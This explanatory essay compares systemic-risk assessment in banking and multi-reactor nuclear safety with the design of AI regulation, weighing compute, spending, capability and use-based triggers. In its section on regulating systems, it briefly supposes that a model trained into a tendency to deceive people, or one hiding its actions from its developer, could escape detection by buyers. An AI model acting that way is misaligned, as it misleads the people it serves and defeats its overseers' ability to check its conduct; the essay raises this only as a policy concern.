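The FSB released its latest list of global systemically important banks on 25 November 2026. It has 29 banks, with JPMorgan Chase alone in the fourth bucket and none in the fifth, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report. BNP Paribas moved up a bucket, and its capital surcharge will rise to 2%, Walker (2026) reports in *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*. New buffers apply 14 months after the list is released, so BNP Paribas has until January 2028 to meet the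 higher surcharge.

The score is only a rough guide to fire sales. One indicator covers assets that might sell at a fire-sale discount, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee. But it adds up one bank's holdings without accounting for other banks that hold the same assets. A hundred medium-sized banks with identical bonds could each score well below 130. Silicon Valley Bank wasn't on the list when it failed in March 2023, after large losses on long-term bonds of a kind that many other banks also owned, but American regulators treated its failure as a threat to the whole system.

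Stress tests can get closer to the problem. In 2009 the Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest American banking groups against the same hypothetical recession, which let it compare the results and add them up. But this kind of test calculates each bank's losses separately, so it would miss the second round of sales in the example. The Bank of England tried to include such reactions in an exercise it finished in 2024, in which about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms described how they would respond to a market shock. The Bank combined their answers and asked the firms to respond again. Some funds were counting on loans that the banks weren't willing to make, which neither side could have discovered alone.

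### Aggregate risk from a bank's own models

Banks also run hundreds of statistical models, for example to estimate how many borrowers will default. American guidance on these models comes closer than any of the three AI laws to describing the risk from several models together.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators on 17 April, describes assessing model risk "both individually and in aggregate" as sound practice. Aggregate risk comes from interactions and dependencies among models, from shared assumptions, data or methods, and from anything else that could affect several models at once. Suppose a bank uses one forecast of house prices in its models of mortgage defaults, collateral and capital needs. If the forecast is too optimistic, all three models will understate risk, even if each passed its own review.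 The guidance also recommends an inventory of models with enough information to understand their risks individually and together.

The new guidance replaced the 2011 version, which had almost the same definition of aggregate risk. It states that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors won't criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

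It also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. A bank that runs a dozen AI agents therefore gets no guidance from it on how to assess them together, though the regulators expect the bank's general risk management to cover them. The regulators plan to ask the public for information about such models, according to KPMG (2026). Each bank also considers only the models it uses. If fifty banks buy the same flawed credit model from one supplier, each can assess its aggregate risk carefully without noticing that the other 49 have the same problem.

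### One reactor at a time

Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of an accident with probabilistic safety assessment, also called probabilistic risk assessment. They list events that could start an accident, such as a loss of power from the grid, and work out which combinations of failures would then lead to damage. The basic result is the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents that damage the fuel in the core, per reactor per year. A common benchmark is 10^-5, or one accident in 100,000 years of running one reactor. Later stages estimate how much radioactive material would escape and how it would affect people.

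The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that writes nuclear safety standards, counts several reactors at 139 of the world's 191 nuclear power sites. Yet the IAEA's *Multi-Unit Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2023) describes the usual practice as analysing one reactor while assuming its neighbours are safe.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the grid connection to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its emergency generators. Three of the six reactors suffered core damage and released radioactive material. The units also affected each other. Hydrogen from Unit 3 travelled through shared ducts and exploded in Unit 4's building, although Unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor. Radiation and debris from one unit slowed work on others. Sharing equipment also helped, because a surviving generator at Unit 6 supplied Unit 5 as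 well.

Engineers had already known about accidents involving several reactors for decades. A 1983 American assessment covered them for a site whose second reactor was never finished.

### Four reactors and one flood

Suppose a site has four reactors, each with a core damage frequency of 10^-5 a year. If they fail independently, the chance that all four suffer core damage in the same year is:

(10^-5)^4 = 10^-20

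Now suppose that a tenth of each reactor's risk comes from a flood that would damage all four. The flood has a 10^-6 chance of happening each year, and the other 9 x 10^-6 of each reactor's risk is still independent.

| Chance per year | All failures independent | A tenth of the risk from a shared flood |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage at a given reactor | 10^-5 | 10^-5 |
| Core damage at one or more reactors | 4 x 10^-5 | 3.7 x 10^-5 |
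| Core damage at two or more reactors | 6 x 10^-10 | 10^-6 |
| Core damage at all four | 10^-20 | 10^-6 |

An inspector who assessed the reactors separately would get 10^-5 for each of the four in both cases. The chance of at least one accident at the site is slightly lower with the flood, because some of the accidents coincide. But the flood makes an accident at two or more reactors well over a thousand times more likely, and those reactors would probably need the same emergency crews and pumps.

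The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this kind of calculation for a real site with two nearly identical reactors. Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, put the frequency of core damage at 1.25 x 10^-4 a year for one reactor and 1.3 x 10^-5 for both together. If the reactors failed independently, the frequency for both would be about 1.6 x 10^-8, so the connections between them make a double accident roughly 800 times more likely. Earthquakes account for about half of the double accidents. In moderately severe earthquakes, 75% of the risk to one reactor is risk to both, and in the most severe earthquakes, all of it is.

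The NRC team got these figures using coupling factors, which express how likely a failure at one reactor is to occur at the other too, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (they always fail together). For most kinds of equipment that can fail from a common cause, the team used 0.2. If a loss of grid power followed by such a failure would damage one core once in a million years, it would damage both about once in five million. The true figure is probably lower, because the team chose cautious factors given how little data it had, and modelled the plant as it was in 2012, before the owners added backup equipment in response to Fukushima.

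### How far regulators require it

IAEA standards require designers of sites with several reactors to account for hazards that could hit all the reactors at once, and require safety assessments to consider the danger that each facility poses to the others. Each government decides whether to make these standards law. The IAEA also has guidance on how to calculate the risk of a whole site in full. The method starts with an assessment of each reactor, adds shared events, shared equipment and the people who would have to respond, and reports the result per site instead of per reactor. The IAEA finds no international consensus on safety goals for a whole site.

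Countries differ on whether they assess nuclear risk per reactor or across a whole site. After Fukushima, Canada's regulator committed to changing its rules to require that risk assessments consider several units (Akl and Yalaoui, *Fukushima Accident Implications on PSA and on the Regulatory Framework in Canada*). Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026) surveyed limits on core damage in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* and found that almost all are per reactor. The UK's targets for deaths outside the plant cover the whole site, while South Korea's apply to each reactor. One South Korean site has nine reactors, so people living nearby could face up to nine times the risk that the target allows for one.

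A consultant told this year's NRC conference that official US guidance still largely treats the reactors on one site in "silos", Nuclear Engineering International reports. He asked how anyone would notice if several small releases of radioactive material, each below its limit, added up to a large one. American engineering societies are still writing a standard for assessing the risk from several reactors together, 15 years after Fukushima. Similarly, the Code of Practice doesn't clearly require a developer to add up the risks from its models.

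### What the AI regulators have

To assess risk from several units together, both finance and nuclear safety needed an authority that could see all the units, data that companies had to provide, and a way to measure how the units were connected.

| Regulator | View across units | Compulsory data | Measure of connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank regulators | Yes, through national supervisors and the Basel Committee | Yearly figures from each large bank | Rough, as part of the score |
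| Nuclear regulators | Yes, for every reactor they license | Each plant's safety case | Coupling factors, where someone has done the study |
| AI Office | Mostly, for models on the EU market | Notifications, incident reports and answers to its requests; also Model Reports from signatories | None |
| California | Partial | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | None |
| New York, from January 2027 | Partial | As in California, plus anything its new office adds by rule | None |

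The AI Office is the closest of the three to a bank supervisor. It could begin to work out, for example, how many hospitals depend on the same model for ordering medicine, using the Model Reports and signatories' descriptions of how their models fit into other companies' systems. But no rule requires it to, and companies that only build agents don't have to send it that information routinely.

California's Office of Emergency Services will mostly learn about problems after they happen, or through summaries each developer writes about itself. Starting in 2027, it must publish a yearly overview of reported incidents, which might reveal a pattern across developers. New York's office could go further by requiring developers to report on components their models share, such as a safety filter or a source of training data.

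### Objections to the comparison

A common complaint is that AI has no record of failures from which to calculate anything like a coupling factor. Nuclear engineers have a milder version of this problem. One speaker at the NRC conference said an industry database held only about 100 events, and data on failures with a common cause are scarce even for a single reactor. Probabilistic assessment doesn't depend on counting past meltdowns, because it is essentially a way of modelling systems, as Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) explain. Engineers can combine measured failure rates for pumps and valves with a diagram of how they connect, but nobody has a comparable diagram of a large AI model.

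Unlike nuclear operators, who can't stage repeated meltdowns as tests, AI developers can run a thousand agents in a simulated market overnight to measure how often they fail together. The results might not carry over to real customers and attackers. For copies of one model, a regulator could start from a coupling factor of 1 and let the developer produce evidence for a lower one.

The shortage of data is a much weaker objection to a score like the one for banks. The Basel Committee decided against estimating each bank's contribution to systemic risk with a quantitative model, because such models were at a very early stage, and instead counts things that supervisors can observe. A regulator could likewise record how many hospitals rely on an AI model and how quickly they could switch to another, without estimating how likely the model is to fail. I think this makes finance the more useful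 precedent for now, even though the nuclear calculations are more precise.

A more difficult difference is that banks and reactors are easy to find and count, while copies of a model are not. A reactor stays in one place, but a developer can start ten thousand copies of a model and delete them the same day. The developer may also not know how many people are running a model they downloaded. Banks can be compared because they report in money, but there is no agreed unit for adding up a model's connections.

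The banking remedy of extra capital doesn't suit AI developers well either. Extra capital helps a bank survive almost any kind of loss, so supervisors needn't predict which kind will occur. Money that an AI developer sets aside could compensate victims of a cyberattack, but it wouldn't keep a hospital's computers running during the attack.

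## Should the law regulate models, systems or companies?

Bank supervisors mostly regulate companies, while drug regulators approve products for particular uses. People who write about AI law disagree about which approach to copy. Most of the argument is about what should trigger the law's requirements, but some of it also concerns what a developer should have to examine.

### The case for starting with the model

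Models are convenient to regulate because one company controls each model before release and regulators can identify it early. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute was the best way to identify models that deserve attention. Developers can estimate it in advance, and the company that rents out the computers can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Evading a compute threshold is also hard, because using less compute with the same methods produces a worse model. But a developer might lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making it much less capable.

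Training compute also tracks cost, which keeps most small companies out of the law's reach. On optimistic assumptions about the price of renting chips, Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million. But they cite evidence that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. After three doublings, or a little over six years, the same training run would cost:

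$70 million / 2^3 ≈ $9 million

A fixed threshold would by then apply to much smaller companies.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why compute was a useful measure for regulators when progress came mainly from larger pre-training runs. They could follow the leading companies by tracking who was buying chips and energy, and could roughly predict how capable the next model would be.

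### What training compute misses

Heim and Koessler treat compute as an indirect measure of risk. More compute usually reduces a model's loss, which is its error on a task such as predicting the next piece of text. Lower loss usually means greater capability, which usually means greater risk. These relationships are all approximate, especially the one between capability and risk, because risk also depends on how many attackers there are and how well their targets can defend themselves.

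Improvements made after pre-training weaken the connection further. Heim and Koessler cite research in which such improvements were worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 x 10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold, and then achieves a 20-fold gain. The model now performs like one trained with:

20 x (9 x 10^24) = 1.8 x 10^26 operations

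That would exceed even the American threshold, but if the improvements took little compute, the model's actual training compute would still be below the European one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give an early example. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, and did better with more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

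*Beyond Training* (2026) lists several ways to build a frontier-level model below a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model, distillation, reusing parts of existing models and giving the model unusually large amounts of inference compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

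One possible fix is to count inference compute too, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends. That's awkward because customers can choose how much to use, and a total across customers would mostly measure the model's popularity. A regulator could instead look at the most compute that a developer lets a customer use on one task. But the developer could change that limit quickly, and it wouldn't bind anyone who had downloaded the model.

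*Beyond Training* claims that training compute triggers every existing regime and that none attaches an obligation to inference. But the European Commission can also designate models on other grounds. The claim about inference is right about the thresholds, since inference doesn't bring an uncovered model under the law, but it is too strong about the duties, because a signatory of the Code of Practice may have to reassess a model when its inference compute increases.

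To address these problems, Heim and Koessler propose using compute only as a first filter. Because compute is a crude measure, it should trigger only fairly cheap duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. If the filter picks out a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money but doesn't have to do anything more.

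This works less well for dangerous models that the filter misses, because their developers never have to run the tests that would reveal the danger. The European Commission can still designate such a model if it learns of the danger some other way, but California and New York have no equivalent power.

### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large companies at the frontier, whichever models they have. For example, the law could cover companies that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plan to spend that much in the current one. Covered companies would have duties concerning their activities as a whole. Ball co-wrote the proposal before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

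One of their examples involves two models from the same developer. The first is a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous, non-public knowledge of biology. The second is much weaker but has some of that knowledge. Each might pass a safety test by itself, but the agent could become dangerous if it can query the weaker model. If a law requires tests only of the most capable models, this danger could go undetected, whereas a law that regulates the company could require it to consider both models together.

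Some dangers don't come from a model, so no test of a model would reveal them. A foreign government might steal a company's secret training method and use it to build its own models, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. The company might also quietly abolish a committee that was meant to prevent such things.

Regulating the company would also make it less important to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. A developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models. It would also have to disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm, whether it called that decision a release, an update or a new tool.

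Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that capabilities are hard to measure, but they argue that this is a real difficulty with the technology, while the law creates the problem of where one model ends and another begins. Their approach does remove that source of confusion. But a developer that wants to avoid a report could still dispute a "substantial capability gain" about as easily as whether a model was "substantially modified".

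Company-wide reports could also draw attention away from particular releases. Suppose a developer reports every six months on 20 models. If it releases a dangerous model two weeks after a report and doesn't regard the release as a major decision, the regulator may hear nothing about it for more than five months. A law could also require a separate report for each new model, but it would then again have to define what counts as a new model.

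### Would a company trigger miss newcomers?

The rules that would apply to a newcomer depend on how much money it has. A start-up that planned to spend $1.2 billion this year would come under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger before it had trained a model or earned anything. Under California's SB 53, it would have no duties until it started training a large enough model, and then only the lighter duties of an ordinary frontier developer until it or its affiliates had enough revenue.

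A start-up that spent $200 million and built a dangerous agent would fall below the $1 billion threshold. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that SB 53 and the RAISE Act may miss very capable agents from smaller organisations because the laws focus on large developers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think this could become a serious problem if dangerous capabilities spread to many companies behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer. Separate company rules might work if there were only a few such firms. Otherwise, they suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, because strict controls on who may possess a model could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They still think the largest developers would need their own rules, since the most advanced models may pose risks that others don't.

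They are less worried about companies splitting up to stay below the threshold. Banking regulators already check whether several firms are under common control, and there are so few frontier developers that an obvious trick would be easy to spot.

### The case for regulating systems and uses

The same model can help a child with homework or control part of a power grid. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the risk from an agent depends on its surroundings, tools and permissions. These can all change after release, so the risk can increase while the legal duties stay the same. They criticise the EU AI Act for focusing on "artifacts", meaning separate models and systems, and say the law should pay more attention to how agents operate in practice.

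Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds, but they think that rules about particular uses should deal with risks such as discrimination in hiring, and that most AI rules shouldn't depend on training compute.

The first difficulty is the number of systems. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If each evaluation took four people a month, the unit could do nine a month, or 108 a year. That might be enough for the most important models, but it would cover only a tiny fraction of the products built on them. Hiring more people is hard. Gardhouse and colleagues estimate that senior technical staff at the AI Office earn the equivalent of $52,000 to $109,000 a year, while METR offers $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles.

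A law could require companies to assess their own systems, but such rules can easily become too broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers were considering until March 2025. It would have required an impact assessment when an AI system influenced decisions about jobs, or about insurance and other important services. They think an employer might have needed one just to advertise a job on social media, since an algorithm helps determine who sees the ad.

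They also think rules about use don't suit some frontier risks. If training gives a model a tendency to deceive people, a shop that buys access to it has little chance of finding out and might be deceived itself.

The developer has the opposite problem, because it knows the model but often not the system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* says a developer "probably cannot" predict how the risks of a bank using its model in Frankfurt differ from those of the same use in London. When a deployer connects systems from several companies, there may be nobody with a duty covering the whole combination. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the AI Act recognises no provider for the whole chain and requires no conformity assessment (a check that a system meets the Act's requirements) of the combination. Gardhouse and colleagues note that companies that make only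 the tools may also fall outside the Act's main categories.

Someone who favours regulating systems could reply that whoever connects the parts should be responsible for the result. That makes sense for the retailer's refund agent, because the retailer chose the payment tool and can test it. But the retailer can't realistically find out whether the model would help with a biological weapon or hide its actions from its developer. A sensible division would make the company that builds the system responsible for ordinary failures and the model's developer responsible for severe, hard-to-detect risks. The developer would have to test the model with common tools and give its customers enough information and control to monitor or stop the agent.

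Gardhouse and colleagues want the AI Office or another central body to address interactions among many agents by pooling information that companies already have to provide under the Act. Pooling this information wouldn't require inspecting every system.

### Combining the triggers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) identifies four kinds of trigger for regulation, based on the developer, the cost of building a model, the model itself, or its impact, such as its number of commercial users. Legislators can combine these, and a law that requires every trigger to be met can apply much more narrowly than one that requires any of them.

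The table applies a 10^26 compute threshold and a $1 billion research threshold to four invented developers.

| Developer | Over 10^26 operations? | Over $1 billion? | Covered if the law requires both | Covered if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory: 3 x 10^26 operations, $5 billion of research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up with one large model: 1.5 x 10^26 operations, $300 million | Yes | No | No | Yes |
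| Rich company using many small models: 6 x 10^25 operations each, $4 billion | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Start-up with a distilled model: 5 x 10^24 operations, $50 million | No | No | No | No |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act come close to the "both" version for most of their duties, although they use revenue instead of research spending. The acts apply to a developer only if it has started training a model above 10^26 operations, so Gardhouse and colleagues are only half right to describe them as moving the trigger from the technology to the developer.

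Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a mixed design, which they see as a reasonable intermediate step, in which training one sufficiently large or expensive model would bring a company's wider activities under the law. The "either" version would close more gaps, but it would also cover some companies with large budgets and mediocre models. That seems acceptable if the first duties are only to report and test.

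No version in the table covers the start-up with the distilled model. A law would need a trigger based on capability or impact to cover it. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Maldonado would leave harms such as discrimination to separate laws about how people use AI.

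Capabilities are hardest to determine during training, when some of the risks may first appear. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that, under a capability trigger, a developer might avoid looking for a dangerous ability if finding it would bring new duties. A law could reduce this incentive by requiring all large developers to test for dangerous abilities, but that would again require a trigger based on compute or spending.

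Another proposal would give companies a larger part in making the rules. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation that the US executive branch is considering. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, a government agency would supervise it, and companies could appeal to that agency and then to a federal court. The organisation could in principle arrange tests between rivals' models, but the companies might write weak rules for themselves.

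### Can the EU update its threshold?

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold, and add benchmarks and other indicators, without new legislation. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets it do this through "delegated acts", which are rules the Commission adopts under powers the EU legislature has given it. But the article doesn't let it classify companies or systems instead of models.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter asked for action when the Commission published the Code in July 2025. In their statement, included in the Future of Life Institute's edition, they warned that a threshold that once covered a handful of models could cover hundreds within a few years. They had drafted the chapter for only 5 to 15 providers.

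Those figures aren't directly comparable, since 15 providers with ten models each would already have 150 models. But many more providers would probably pass the threshold too as computing got cheaper. Besides limiting the duties to risks specific to the frontier, the chairs suggested three remedies:

- raising the threshold;
- giving providers a quick and reliable way to contest a model's classification;
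- considering thresholds based on capability or other factors.

They also recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

Raising the threshold once wouldn't help for long. Heim and Koessler reported that the compute used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it increases tenfold in:

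log(10) / log(4) ≈ 1.7 years

A threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore soon have the same problem. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

It is unclear whether the compute threshold should go up or down. One reason to lower it is that better training methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute, but regulators would have a reason to raise it if they learned that models just above it are fairly safe. Heim and Koessler discuss both possibilities.

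France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and letting providers rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states that September, but by April 2026 it hadn't committed to a change. It doesn't appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold by early December 2026.

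It has commissioned research that could support one. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose reviewing the threshold regularly and suggest ways to check what developers declare, including monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers.

Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes measuring capability directly. It combines scores on tests of subjects such as mathematics, science and coding, with weights set by a statistical method. A model would count as having high-impact capabilities if its combined score reached a level based on a reference model the regulator chose. This would cover a capable distilled model that falls below a compute threshold. However, the regulator could not apply the measure until there was a model to test, and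 would need to replace the tests as they became too easy.

### California's review

The review of SB 53's definitions is due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology invited comments on it until 1 June 2026 through its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. As of August 2026, the state's register, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no completed report.

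Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts of the bill would have let the attorney general change the definitions by regulation. An amendment replaced that power with recommendations from the department, according to a California Assembly analysis.

The statute's preference for early, simple and externally verifiable tests favours some triggers over others:

| Possible trigger | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders verify it? |
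|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | Fairly, apart from disputes over what counts | Yes, with help from the company that supplies the computers |
| Planned research spending | Yes | Fairly, apart from disputes over what counts as AI research | Partly, from budgets and accounts |
| Last year's revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes, from accounts |
| Benchmark scores | No | Only if everyone uses the same tests | Yes, with access to the model |
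| Number of users | No | Only if someone defines a user | Partly |

The department will therefore find it easier to recommend a new compute or spending threshold than one based on capability, even though capability is more directly related to the danger the law addresses. The statute doesn't rule out a capability test, because the definitions must also reflect the scientific literature and identify frontier models.

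The department must align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with a trigger based on research spending and left SB 53 in force, the department would have a strong reason to recommend the same trigger.
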